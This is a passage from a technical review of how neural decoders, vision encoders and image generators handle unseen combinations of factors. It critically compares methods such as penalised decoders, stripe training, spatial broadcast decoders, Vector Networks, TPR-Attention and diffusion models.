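L_ent = −η₁ Σ pₙ ln pₙ and L_var = η₂ Σ [Var(vₙ) + Var(uₙ)],

where η₁ and η₂ set the weight of each penalty. The entropy penalty L_ent is zero when one pattern has all the strength and largest when all r patterns are equally strong, so it favours a low rank. The variance penalty L_var is zero when the patterns are constant along both rows and columns.

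Liang and colleagues compared four versions of the network over many runs:

| Penalties | Error on training positions | Error on held-out positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest of the four | Highest of the four |
| Entropy only | Not singled out | Slightly better than with none |
| Variance only | Higher | Much better than with none |
| Both | Low | Lowest of the four |

They attribute the improvement mainly to the low rank, which stops the network from memorising every combination separately. But low rank can't fully explain it, because a vertical stripe with a gap where it crosses the hole also has rank 1. Such a stripe is the same peak across the columns, multiplied by a profile that is 1 in some rows and 0 in others, so the entropy penalty is as low for a broken stripe as for a whole one.

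The variance penalty distinguishes a stripe with a gap from an unbroken one. A profile with 20 ones and 8 zeros has a variance of 0.20, while an unbroken stripe has a variance of zero, so the penalty pushes the network to fill the gap. It also flattens the peak across the columns, and the network uses that peak to place the bump. This may be why the variance penalty alone raised the error on the training positions.

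The image-sized matrices for each coordinate value seem to help only if each one contains a stripe that continues through the hole. The version without penalties also had these matrices, and it did worst on the held-out positions. The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Liang and colleagues draw, which is that a network must represent each factor separately in pixel space.

This remedy requires the designer to know the task well enough to list the factors and their values, give each value its own matrix, and favour patterns that run straight along rows or columns. A thin diagonal line across a 28 by 28 canvas has rank 28, so the same penalties would work against a factor that moved the bump diagonally. A coordinate value that never occurred in training would also have an untrained matrix. Liang and colleagues tested the method only on bumps, and it also worked when the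 held-out region was a corner.

### Training on stripes

Their second remedy keeps an ordinary decoder and changes the training set. They added examples in which one coordinate lies on the canvas and the other is set to −1, outside it. The correct picture is then a stripe across the whole canvas, vertical for an x value and horizontal for a y value. A 28 by 28 canvas has 56 such stripes.

The stripes give the network examples of what x = 14 does in every row, including the rows that cross the central hole in the training data. The training bumps around that hole leave the pixel at (14, 14) almost blank, but the stripe for x = 14 makes it completely dark. The combination of x = 14 and y = 14 is still missing from the training set.

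After training on stripes alone, the decoder drew a cross at unseen positions, with one full vertical stripe and one full horizontal stripe. It had never received two real coordinates together, so it evidently added its responses to them. The data didn't require this result, even for an additive model. In the graph from the previous section, every x value is joined only to the "absent" value of y, and every y value only to the "absent" value of x, which leaves two separate pieces. An additive model could therefore add any fixed picture to the cross without changing its training error, though this decoder evidently added little or nothing.

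When the training set also included bumps from outside the held-out region, the decoder learned to draw single bumps inside it. A later layer can turn a cross into a bump with a simple threshold. Suppose the vertical stripe has darkness a at some pixel and the horizontal stripe has darkness b. Their sum is 2 where the stripes cross, and about 1 along the middle of each arm away from the crossing. A ReLU unit that subtracts 1 computes

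max(0, a + b − 1),

which gives 1 at the crossing and about 0 along the arms.

The correct darkness is the product ab. Wherever a + b is greater than 1, the threshold falls short of it by

ab − (a + b − 1) = (1 − a)(1 − b).

This difference is zero along the row and column through the centre of the bump, where a or b is 1. The error never exceeds 0.25 at any pixel. For σ = 1, the squared error totals about 0.31 over the picture, compared with 6.3 for a blank picture. Further layers could reduce this error. A threshold can't repair the broken cross that an ordinary decoder produces, because the cross's arms never meet.

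The threshold also has to work at positions where the decoder was never trained to draw a bump. A convolutional decoder uses the same filters across the image, so a threshold learned outside the hole also applies inside it. A multilayer perceptron has separate weights for every output pixel, so it would be less likely to apply the same threshold everywhere.

Liang and colleagues found units that fit this account in a convolutional network trained on stripes and 100 bumps. Of the units they plotted, those in early layers responded mainly to one coordinate, while those in deeper layers responded to small areas where particular values of x and y met. These are sample units, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show that the output depends on it. One could test this by switching off the stripe-like units and checking whether the bumps in the held-out region disappear.

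This approach mainly requires pictures that show one factor without the others. That may be possible for colour and shape, because multiplying an all-red canvas by a white circle on black gives a red circle. But there is no obvious way to show a square without giving it a position. Liang and colleagues note that stripes also helped diffusion models in an earlier version of the bump task. They leave standard disentanglement datasets and more natural images to future work.

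### How many pictures the stripes save

The same group also measured how many training pictures a decoder needs to reach 90 per cent accuracy on canvases of different sizes N, counting a drawing as correct if its darkest pixel was at the requested x and y. The number grew roughly as N³ when the decoder was trained on bumps alone, but in proportion to N when it was trained on 2N stripes and about 7N bumps.

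The cubic growth is puzzling because an N by N canvas has only N² whole-pixel positions. The table takes the formulas literally, with no constant factor in front of N³:

| N | Whole-pixel positions, N² | Bumps alone, N³ | 2N stripes and 7N bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 28 | 784 | 21,952 | 252 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 576 |

A growth rate leaves out the constant factor, so the true number of training pictures may be cN³ with a small c. On a 28 by 28 canvas, c would have to be at most 1/28 for the pictures to fit on the grid. But cN³ exceeds N², the number of whole-pixel positions, once N is larger than 1/c. Cubic growth can't continue indefinitely for these positions, because at some size the training set would contain all of them.

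Liang and colleagues don't report the constant or the spacing of the positions. They may have placed bumps between pixels, as Liang, Fiete and Liu did for their diffusion model, where positions were a tenth of a pixel apart. That spacing gives about 100N² positions, enough for N³ pictures up to N = 100. Or the cubic curve may hold only for the range of sizes they tried. The safest conclusion is that decoders trained on bumps alone need rapidly growing amounts of data, whatever the exact exponent.

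The 2N figure for stripes alone also doesn't show how many pictures a decoder needs to learn to draw bumps. A cross is darkest where its stripes meet, so a decoder that draws only crosses still passes the test. For actual bumps, the comparison should use the 9N pictures in the combined training set. On a 28 by 28 canvas, that is 252 pictures, about a third of the number of positions, so the saving is modest. The saving grows with the canvas, and 9N is only about four and a half times 2N − 1, the theoretical minimum number of combinations for a learner that already knows how the factors combine.

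### Coordinates at every pixel

Years before the bump experiment, *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposed a decoder that needs no special training pictures. The filters of an ordinary convolutional decoder have no direct information about their position in the image, so the network has to derive each location from its first layers and from the edges of each layer.

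The spatial broadcast decoder copies the entire code to every position in a grid the size of the image and appends each position's fixed horizontal and vertical coordinates. A few convolutional layers then compute the image without upsampling. The standard version has three layers with 4 by 4 filters, so each output pixel depends on an area of only 10 by 10 positions.

In the bump task, the decoder could compare each pixel's position with the requested one, as in the CoordConv decoder of Liu and colleagues. If the network uses only the difference between the two positions, a bump in the hole isn't a new case.

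Watters and colleagues tested a similar hole in the training data with VAEs trained on 500,000 images of white circles. They left out circles whose horizontal and vertical positions both fell in the middle half of the range, which removed a quarter of the area. They then encoded images from the missing region and plotted the codes. The codes formed an almost regular grid that continued through the hole when the VAE had a broadcast decoder, but were badly tangled when it had an ordinary one. The broadcast decoder also helped when the missing region was a corner, although the group found this case harder.

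These plots show how the encoder arranges unseen images, but unlike the bump experiment, they don't measure whether the decoder draws correct pictures from codes in the hole. Still, the two models differed mainly in their decoders, so the choice of decoder affected what the encoder learned. When a decoder can easily use coordinates, training favours an encoder that represents position in a regular way.

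A network given coordinates can still learn a separate rule for the middle of the image instead of working with relative positions. This may be why the broadcast decoder failed on squares in the middle of the image in the experiments of Montero and colleagues.

Watters and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the coordinates mattered by shuffling them once before training. Each pixel still had a unique pair of numbers, but neighbouring pixels no longer had similar ones. On coloured sprites, the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information the best unit carries about a factor than the second-best, fell from 0.147 to 0.104. The total loss rose from 329 to 363, which was worse than the ordinary decoder's 347. The coordinates therefore help because they follow the regular layout of the image, and unique labels alone aren't an adequate substitute.

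Copying the code to every pixel seems to matter too. When the group added coordinates to each layer of an ordinary enlarging decoder, position became continuous in the code but stayed entangled with other factors. They also tested replacing more and more of the broadcast decoder's layers with enlarging ones. The MIG fell from 0.147 with no layers replaced to 0.110 with three replaced, but the reported spread was between 0.03 and 0.06, so this is weak evidence.

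In another experiment, the circles varied in horizontal position and hue, again with a hole of held-out combinations in the middle. FactorVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between units, severely contracted the hole in its code. This follows from the penalty, because position and hue are not independent in data with a hole, and shrinking the hole makes the units look more independent. Penalising dependence can therefore distort the region where the model should recombine the factors.

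The broadcast decoder assumes only that absolute position in the image is useful, and it doesn't need a list of factors or their values. Watters and colleagues warn that this assumption could hurt performance on other data, since an ordinary decoder may more easily place patterns relative to each other. The benefit was largest for position and least clear for circles that varied only in redness and greenness. On rendered rooms, the decoder needed three extra layers to produce good images. All the datasets were computer-generated, and they ranged from simple shapes to 3D models of chairs.

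### Weights assembled for each input

Pokel and Grewe proposed a more radical change in May 2026. In an ordinary network, each layer applies the same weight matrix to every input. A layer of their Vector Network instead has a library of small reusable pieces. Piece i consists of two patterns, sᵢ in the layer's input and uᵢ in its output, and their product uᵢsᵢᵀ is a weight matrix of rank 1. For each input, the network infers which pieces to combine:

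W = Σ gᵢ uᵢsᵢᵀ,

where most of the coefficients gᵢ are zero.

The layer finds the coefficients by minimising

E = ½‖x − Sg‖² + λ Σ|gᵢ| + ½‖h − Ug‖²,

where x is the layer's input, the columns of S and U are the patterns sᵢ and uᵢ, and h is a target from the layer above. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the input, the second keeps the number of active pieces small, and the third rewards agreement with the layer above. The network repeatedly passes through its layers in both directions, adjusts the coefficients and sets the small ones to zero. Once they settle, learning changes only the active pieces, in proportion to their coefficients and the remaining error.

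Before testing this network, Pokel and Grewe repeated the bump experiment. Their convolutional and VAE-based decoders also had high errors inside the hole, which independently confirms the basic failure. When the missing positions formed a ring, a convolutional decoder's held-out error was 4.57 times its training error, compared with 1.04 times for the Vector Network. In the main experiment, this ratio fell slightly with depth for the Vector Network but rose for the convolutional decoders.

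A ratio near 1 shows only that a decoder is about as accurate in the held-out region as elsewhere, so absolute errors are needed too. Pokel and Grewe compare their network with a hand-factorised decoder, in which one part draws a profile for x, another draws a profile for y, and the decoder multiplies the two. Their appendix gives these mean squared errors for decoders trained on single bumps:

| Decoder | One unseen bump | Two bumps | Three bumps |
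|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-factorised, one product | 0.000020 | 0.0073 | 0.011 |
| Hand-factorised, sum of three products | 0.000026 | 0.0081 | 0.012 |
| Full Vector Network | 0.0040 | 0.00037 | 0.00044 |

On the original problem of a single unseen bump, the simple hand-factorised decoder's error is 200 times smaller than the Vector Network's. This conflicts with the main text, where Pokel and Grewe say that the hand-factorised decoder is more predictable than a convolutional one but limited in accuracy, and that their own network improves on both. The hand-factorised decoder's low error makes sense because the bump is exactly a product of two profiles. Letting the decoder sum several products didn't help, because the extra ones became redundant copies.

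An error of 0.0040 may not be low. If the bumps have σ = 1 and a peak darkness of 1, a blank 28 by 28 picture has a mean squared error of 0.0040 or 0.0080, depending on which common definition of the bump's width is used. Other versions of the Vector Network have much lower errors, but those come from tests with two or more bumps. It remains uncertain from these figures how well the full network draws one bump in the hole.

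Another reason the results for several bumps are hard to interpret is that adding the bumps' input codes loses the pairing of x and y values. Adding the codes for bumps at (5, 5) and (20, 20) activates x = 5, x = 20, y = 5 and y = 20, and so does adding the codes for bumps at (5, 20) and (20, 5). Given this input, the hand-factorised decoder draws all four bumps, and no other decoder could determine which two are correct. The Vector Network's low error therefore suggests that it received more information about the pairs, such as a separate code for each bump.

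Pokel and Grewe also varied the network's design and compared two-bump errors. A version with one layer and up to 16 active pieces had an error of 0.00027. Two layers with up to eight active pieces reduced this to 0.000095, and a third layer made little difference. They credit both the extra depth and the smaller number of pieces, but that comparison changed both at once. Giving more weight to the signal from the layer above reduced the three-layer version's error by 23 per cent.

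Another series of tests removed hand-built parts, including direct supervision of the patterns and a loss that separated the two axes. The ratio of held-out to training error was 1.31 with all these parts, rose to 1.56 partway through the removals, and fell to 1.19 without any of them. Factorisation in this network therefore doesn't seem to depend on those parts, though again the ratio doesn't measure absolute accuracy.

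When the models were given the finished image as input instead of the coordinates, they all handled two bumps with errors of around 0.00001, because they only had to copy the image. The difficulty arises when a network has to turn 56 coordinate units into 784 pixels. These results agree with the earlier autoencoder experiments on holes in curved surfaces, where the input also contained the correct answer.

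Vector Networks build in less specific knowledge than the other remedies. Their design assumes that a few reusable pieces can explain each input, but includes no information about how pixels are arranged. Pokel and Grewe also tested them more widely. In simulations of moving bodies, a network trained on one force at a time predicted motion under several forces together more accurately than the alternatives did. On MNIST, a network trained on single handwritten digits reconstructed sums, overlays and corrupted versions. In the hardest of these tests, its errors were roughly a tenth of those of comparable autoencoders. The digits are real handwriting, but the researchers generated the combinations artificially.

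Many of these tests involve addition: forces add up, and so do the images in some of the digit tests. The Vector Network reconstructs its input as Sg, a weighted sum of stored patterns, so adding two sets of coefficients always adds the two reconstructions. This helps when the target is a sum, but it doesn't guarantee success on the bump, which is a product. On one-dimensional signals with nested functions, such as a sine of a cosine, a transformer and the sequence model Mamba were more accurate than the Vector Network at reconstruction, but the Vector Network was better at predicting a missing part of the signal.

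Pokel and Grewe suggest that their learning rule discourages memorisation because it changes only the pieces that the network has already selected, but they acknowledge that they can't yet fully explain why this should favour generalisation. The network also has to search repeatedly for coefficients, which makes it much slower than one that processes each input in a single pass.

### Named slots for each property

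*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, from August 2026, builds the separation of factors directly into the code. It represents an object as a tensor product representation, or TPR,

O = Σ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ,

where rⱼ is a vector for a role, such as colour, and fⱼ is a vector for its value, such as red. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Since the role vectors are perpendicular to each other, multiplying the object by the role vector for colour recovers exactly the value stored under colour. The attention mechanism uses this to find an object, extract one of its properties and attach that property to another role.

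The test adapts the composition task of Montero and colleagues, in which one object must take on a property of another. Training leaves out red squares, squares on the right, or large objects on the right. Over five runs, one layer of TPR-Attention had lower error on the missing combinations than one layer of ordinary attention or a ResNet layer. But TPR-Attention is given the roles and the property to replace, so its structure already matches most of the task.

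The paper also tests factors that interact. In one version, the code contains an extra vector that depends on shape and colour together through a random table M. With one-hot codes for shape and colour, each combination selects its own entries in M. If those entries are independent, a network can't infer the vector for red squares from blue squares or red circles. It can copy the vector when an input already contains a red square, but no learner could work it out when the red square has to be created from two familiar objects. A lower error in that case must come from the rest of the code or from a better guess, so it isn't evidence that the network has learned the interaction.

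Of these methods, TPR-Attention requires the most prior knowledge, because the researchers supply every factor value from dSprites by hand. The experiments use no encoder or decoder, so the network never processes or generates an image. They show that slots can stay separate through one layer of processing, but the paper leaves open whether the advantage would remain with several layers.

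## Evidence from larger vision encoders and image generators

Most of the decoders that succeeded in a held-out region had help from a designer who knew the factors. Large vision models learn from photographs and captions, without a list of factors. Some still separate factors fairly well, and one kind of image generator recombines them almost perfectly in small tests. It is much harder to find out how these models handle combinations missing from web data.

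### What stable recognition requires of a code

CLIP is an encoder that learned from web images and captions to give a picture and its caption similar codes. A linear readout can then name the colour or shape in a picture from its code. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues ask what the codes must look like if readouts trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. They set three requirements:

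- Divisibility: for every combination of labels, some code exists to which the readouts would give exactly those labels.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations label all the others correctly too.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give every image the same probabilities.

Transferability already implies divisibility. The group lists divisibility separately because it shows that the code needs at least k dimensions for k factors, however many values each factor has.

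For factors with two values each, they prove that the requirements force every code to be a sum,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ,

where uᵢ depends only on the value of factor i. The step from red to blue must also be at right angles to the step from square to circle, and likewise for every other pair of factors. The proof covers two kinds of permitted training set. One is any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. The other is a base combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. In the same setting, codes with this structure are also sufficient for generalisation.

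The proof uses the known result that if a linear readout can separate two classes, long training with the usual loss moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin. Stability requires this boundary to be the same whichever combinations are missing.

An example with two factors shows how important stability is. A red square has the code (0, 0), a blue square (1, 0), a red circle (0, 1) and a blue circle (1, 1). If a colour readout is trained on any three of these, the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line at 0.5.

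If both circles move 0.3 to the right, each code is still a colour vector plus a shape vector, but the two steps meet at about 73 degrees. The colour boundary is a vertical line at 0.5 when the red circle is missing and at 0.8 when the blue square is missing. It is tilted when either the blue circle or the red square is missing. The colour readouts now disagree on codes that lie between these boundaries, so stability fails. However, each colour readout still labels its missing combination correctly, and so does each shape readout.

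In this example, the right angle is necessary for stability but not for correct answers. A small distortion that broke the sum wouldn't cause errors either, because each missing code lies some way from the boundary. Only larger distortions cause errors. Moving the circles by 0.5 puts two of the four missing combinations exactly on a boundary. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that real models may meet only approximately. The "requires" in their title therefore applies to their strict definition, and a model can label every unseen combination correctly without meeting it.

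The theorem also assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the readouts are retrained. It therefore can't explain how an encoder learns to encode unseen combinations correctly, which is where the autoencoders of Montero and colleagues failed. It applies only to readouts that predict factors, not to decoders that generate images.

### How close pretrained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues then measured existing encoders: several versions of CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They estimated the vector for each factor value by averaging the codes of all images with that value. They added these vectors together for each combination of values and calculated how much of the variation between codes the sums explain, counting only the directions useful for naming the factors.

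The sums had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6 on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal (photorealistic renders of animals). The rest of the variation depends on particular combinations of factors or on something outside the list of factors. For a network with random weights, the R² was 0.12 to 0.42.

The angles came closer to the ideal. The average cosine similarity was about 0.53 to 0.55 between steps within one factor and 0.09 to 0.12 between steps for different factors, where 0.1 corresponds to about 84 degrees. In the random network, steps for different factors had an average similarity of 0.32, or about 71 degrees.

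Encoders with a higher R² also did better on unseen combinations. The group trained readouts on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others, and the relationship held on all three datasets. It also held when they varied the training share from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. This extends the link between additive codes and generalisation from the small networks in their data-scaling study to much larger ones. The link is still a correlation, though, because an encoder that is better at vision overall might score well on both measures.

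The accuracy figures look more favourable because they are averages over factors. If accuracy were 90 per cent on each of six factors and the errors were independent, all six labels would be right for only about 53 per cent of images. The combinations were also new only to the readouts. The encoders may have seen them during their own training, which could have raised the accuracy.

### Overlap as a warning of failure

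The directions that represent the factors can all be at right angles to each other only if the code has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Language models seem to store far more features than they have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this overlap predicts which combinations fail. All its tests used language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about vision.

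They estimate a direction aᵢ for each feature involved in a combination, using inputs that contain only one of the concepts or average over many contexts. Their measure, compositional interference, is

CI = maxᵢ (1/m) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where m is the number of directions and the sum runs over all j other than i. With two directions, CI is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is zero at a right angle and 0.25 at 60 degrees. Nobody has to run the model on the combination itself.

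Lu and colleagues also tested two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. They took one direction from the question of who wrote the book and another from the question of when George Orwell was born. They kept only cases in which the model could answer both parts, so that any failure came from combining them. For Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, accuracy fell as CI rose, with a correlation of −0.855 after the questions were binned by CI.

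Binning averages out the differences between individual questions, so this figure overstates how well one could predict a single failure. However, CI also ranked individual questions better than the model's overall failure rate would. The same was true for small transformers trained on artificial commands and for facts asked in other languages, except for Chinese in one model.

The group first subtracted the average activity for each type of prompt, because it would otherwise dominate the angles, and chose the best layer using a tenth of the data. For the artificial commands, they checked that command length and the frequency of word pairs did not explain the result. But in the large models, overlap could still be a by-product of something else, such as how rarely two ideas occur together in the training text.

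Shape and size are a particularly difficult pair for image classifiers. If overlap is the cause, a similar test on a vision encoder should show that their directions are closer together than those of easier pairs.

### Recognising a picture by redrawing it

A decoder makes it possible to check an encoder's output, because a wrong code usually produces the wrong image. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that learning to generate images and then inverting that process should generalise more easily than learning to recognise images directly.

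Like Lachapelle and colleagues, they assume that a picture is a sum of contributions from separate slots, one for each animal or background, but they also allow limited polynomial interactions between slots. Without interactions, a change in one slot has the same effect on the picture whatever the other slots contain, even in combinations that never occurred in training. A designer can therefore build this rule into the decoder or penalise violations of it.

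The inverse has no such simple form. Suppose two objects have strengths a and b, with a at least as large as b, and two pixels have the values p = a + b and q = a² + b². Each pixel is a plain sum of two contributions. But recovering a requires

a = (p + √(2q − p²)) / 2,

in which the two pixels interact. Brady and colleagues prove that when there are many more pixels than factors, the slopes and curvatures of a correct encoder at a given image can be almost anything. A constraint remains only along the directions in which real images vary, and nobody knows these directions for images that are missing from the training data. This limits what a designer can enforce on an encoder. Ordinary training might still find an encoder that generalises.

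To test this, they used 43,520 PUG images, each showing two animals from 32 categories on one of ten backgrounds. They removed certain pairings from training and counted an answer only if both animals and the background were right. The table gives percentages for encoders trained from scratch, all of which scored at least 99.8 on familiar pairings:

| Pairings missing from training | Better of two encoders trained with labels | Encoder from a VAE trained without labels |
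|---|---|---|
| Animal with background | 0.008 | 7.9 |
| Animal with texture | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Animal with animal | 98.0 | 99.9 |

The labelled encoders did no better on unseen backgrounds than random guessing among the 10,240 possible sets of labels. They may have learned a shortcut, inferring the background from the animal, which gives the wrong answer for every new pairing. New pairs of animals were easy, probably because the animals never cover each other in these images.

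The group then used the VAE's decoder in two ways, called replay and search. In replay, they trained the encoder to recover shuffled slots from the decoder's output, similar to the consistency loss in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. In search, they started from the encoder's code for a new image and adjusted it until the decoder's output matched the image.

Replay raised accuracy on unseen backgrounds from 7.9 to 83.4 per cent without any new images, and search improved it further. Search also helped with unseen textures, but replay couldn't, because an animal and its texture share a slot and can't be shuffled separately. As with the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues, the method recombines objects more easily than the properties of one object.

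Replay can work only if the decoder draws unseen combinations reasonably well, which the bump decoders failed to do. This task is easier in one respect, because nearly every pixel shows either an animal or the background, so the decoder mainly has to choose which slot determines each pixel. In the bump task, every pixel depends on both factors.

The penalty on interactions between slots seems to matter less than the slots themselves. A more flexible decoder without the penalty still reached 78.5 per cent with replay. In a separate comparison, a convolutional decoder without slots gained much less from search. Some of the gain from search may have come from the procedure also favouring codes that the classifier could label with confidence.

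The extra accuracy takes a lot of computing time. One training step for a batch of 32 images took about 55 milliseconds with a labelled encoder and 366 with the VAE. Replay added 170 milliseconds for each of 15,000 steps, or about 43 minutes in total. Search took 215 milliseconds per step and up to 750 steps per batch, which is up to about five seconds per image. Replay only has to be done once, but search has to run again for every new image.

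Encoders pretrained on large image collections also did much better on the missing backgrounds without any decoder, and accuracy generally rose with the scale of pretraining. This suggests that more data can replace the built-in structure. But the pretraining images may have included a penguin in a desert, so the test combinations were not necessarily new to these encoders.

### Continuous and discrete image generators

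For generators, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* gives the most detailed comparison. Its main test uses pictures of a circle or a triangle that is either large or small and either red or blue. The training pictures show only a large red circle and the three variants that differ from it in one factor. These four combinations are the minimum needed to determine an additive function of three two-valued factors.

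A level-1 combination, such as a large blue triangle, differs from the nearest training combination in one factor, while the only level-2 combination, a small blue triangle, differs in two. Classifiers trained on all eight combinations check whether each generated picture has the requested shape, colour and size.

The study starts from two image generators, DiT and MaskGIT. DiT is a transformer-based diffusion model that works with continuous codes. MaskGIT divides the picture into a grid and represents each cell by an entry from a fixed codebook. It learns to predict hidden entries as categories, so its training loss does not depend on how closely a wrong entry resembles the correct one.

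The intermediate models MAR and GIVT hide cells as MaskGIT does, but predict continuous values instead of categories. MAR does this by diffusion, and it recombined the factors well. GIVT uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions, without diffusion, and most of the improvement over MaskGIT already appeared with GIVT's change from categories to continuous values. DiT worked whether its tokenizer, the network that compresses the picture before generation, was continuous or trained with a codebook.

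The percentages below also include two transformers that generate the grid one cell at a time:

| Model and instructions | Familiar | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, exact factor values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| MaskGIT, exact factor values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Cell by cell, categories | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| Cell by cell, continuous values | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| DiT, text descriptions | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
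| DiT, incomplete text descriptions | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |

Random choices would get 12.5 per cent of the pictures right, so MaskGIT's 0.7 per cent is a systematic error. Changing its learning rate, depth, batch size and training time did not fix this. However, the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because the continuous models also receive continuous codes as input and the study treats the two changes as one.

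The bottom rows are most relevant to commercial generators, which usually learn from captions. Captions replace an exact size with a word like "large" and often omit a factor. With incomplete descriptions, DiT did almost as badly as MaskGIT on the small blue triangle, even though its objective was still continuous. Its accuracy on familiar pictures also fell, but by far less.

When DiT received incomplete factor information, it typically generated the closest combination from its training data, such as a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Unlike the bump decoders' blends, these images look normal but show the wrong combination.

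The study also tried to repair MaskGIT with a second objective based on JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). MaskGIT still predicts codebook entries, but a small added network also predicts MaskGIT's internal activity for some parts of the picture from its activity for others. Training penalises the squared error of this prediction, which gives the middle layers a continuous target.

This clearly improved level-2 pictures, but they were still worse than DiT's. It also separated the factors more inside the network. When the researchers switched off the units most important for colour, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on combinations that differed in colour and by only 5 on those that differed in shape. In the ordinary MaskGIT, the drops were 18 and 15 points. Switching off units tests their effect directly, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation between scores. The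 explanation for why a continuous target separates the factors is still a hypothesis.

The difference between the two kinds of generator also appeared in real driving videos. The training data left out right turns by day and left turns at night. The researchers found the real clip most similar to each generated clip and checked whether it showed the intended combination. It did for 47 and 43 per cent of clips from the continuous model, and for 18 and 14 per cent from the discrete one, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

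### Diffusion models that assemble patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how a diffusion model can produce new pictures from memorised pieces. Their starting point is a puzzle. If a model with no architectural limits fitted its training images x₁, …, x_N perfectly, its best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy picture x would be

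D(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2s²),

where s is the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, the weights are similar and the estimate is a blend of many training images. As the noise decreases, the closest training image gets almost all the weight. The model would therefore end with a copy of a training image and never generate anything new.

A convolutional network prevents this because each output pixel depends only on the patch of input around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The weights are then computed by comparing patches instead of whole images, so different parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different training images. According to the summary in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Kamb and Ganguli prove that such models create new images by combining local patches from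 the training images.

Patch models and bump decoders both reuse their training pictures, but a bump decoder adds up whole pictures, while a patch model fills each place with a piece of one. The bump decoder therefore leaves the middle of a held-out hole blank. A patch model could draw a clean bump there by copying the bump from a training picture where it appeared somewhere else.

Comparing images patch by patch could also explain why a model draws extra bumps. If each patch is much smaller than the canvas, a local comparison can't detect that the picture already has a bump elsewhere. The diffusion model of Liang, Fiete and Liu drew several bumps early in training but later learned not to, so it must have used more than local appearance.

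The formula suggests another reason why diffusion models and ordinary decoders might fail differently. A decoder trained on squared error draws its picture in one step, so if the picture is a blend, no later step can correct it. A diffusion model can start with a blend and move towards a sharper image as the noise decreases. This would fit the diffusion model's success at drawing combinations left out of its training data, though nobody has tested the explanation on that model.

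The patch theory also doesn't explain how a model puts the bump at the requested coordinates. *Local mechanisms of compositional generalization in conditional diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends the approach to models that follow instructions. It reports a proof that correct recombination, in a precise sense, is equivalent to each part of the estimate depending on only a few pixels and a few of the instructions. Both theories rely on locality or other architectural assumptions that don't match the transformers in the generator study, so they can't account for DiT's results. A transformer may recombine factors by a different mechanism.

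### Why unseen combinations are hard to certify

In the small datasets, researchers know every factor of every image and can remove a combination completely. Brady and colleagues chose PUG images for this reason, and note that real photographs don't come with their factors listed. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* calls the unknown and entangled factors of web data a fundamental limitation in studying large models.

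Searching captions can't show that a combination is missing from a training set, because the caption of an image of a penguin in a desert may mention only the penguin. Checking every image would take too long, and a random sample can miss rare combinations. If someone checked 1,000 random images and found no penguin in a desert, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 1.2 million images in a collection of 400 million.

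An automatic search depends on an encoder to recognise the combination, and encoders are least reliable on unusual combinations. An empty result might therefore mean that the images don't exist or that the encoder mislabelled them. It is also unclear what should count as the same combination, since a model may learn nearly everything it needs to handle a penguin in a desert from images of penguins on sandy beaches.

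Tests on rare prompts don't settle whether an image generator can recombine factors. It may produce a correct picture because its training data included a similar image, and errors may come from the text encoder that processes the prompt rather than from the generator itself. In the small tests, text descriptions reduced accuracy even on familiar combinations. Separating these explanations would require training a large model from scratch on realistic images with known factors. Brady and colleagues suggest generating such a dataset with a graphics program or a neural network that renders images.
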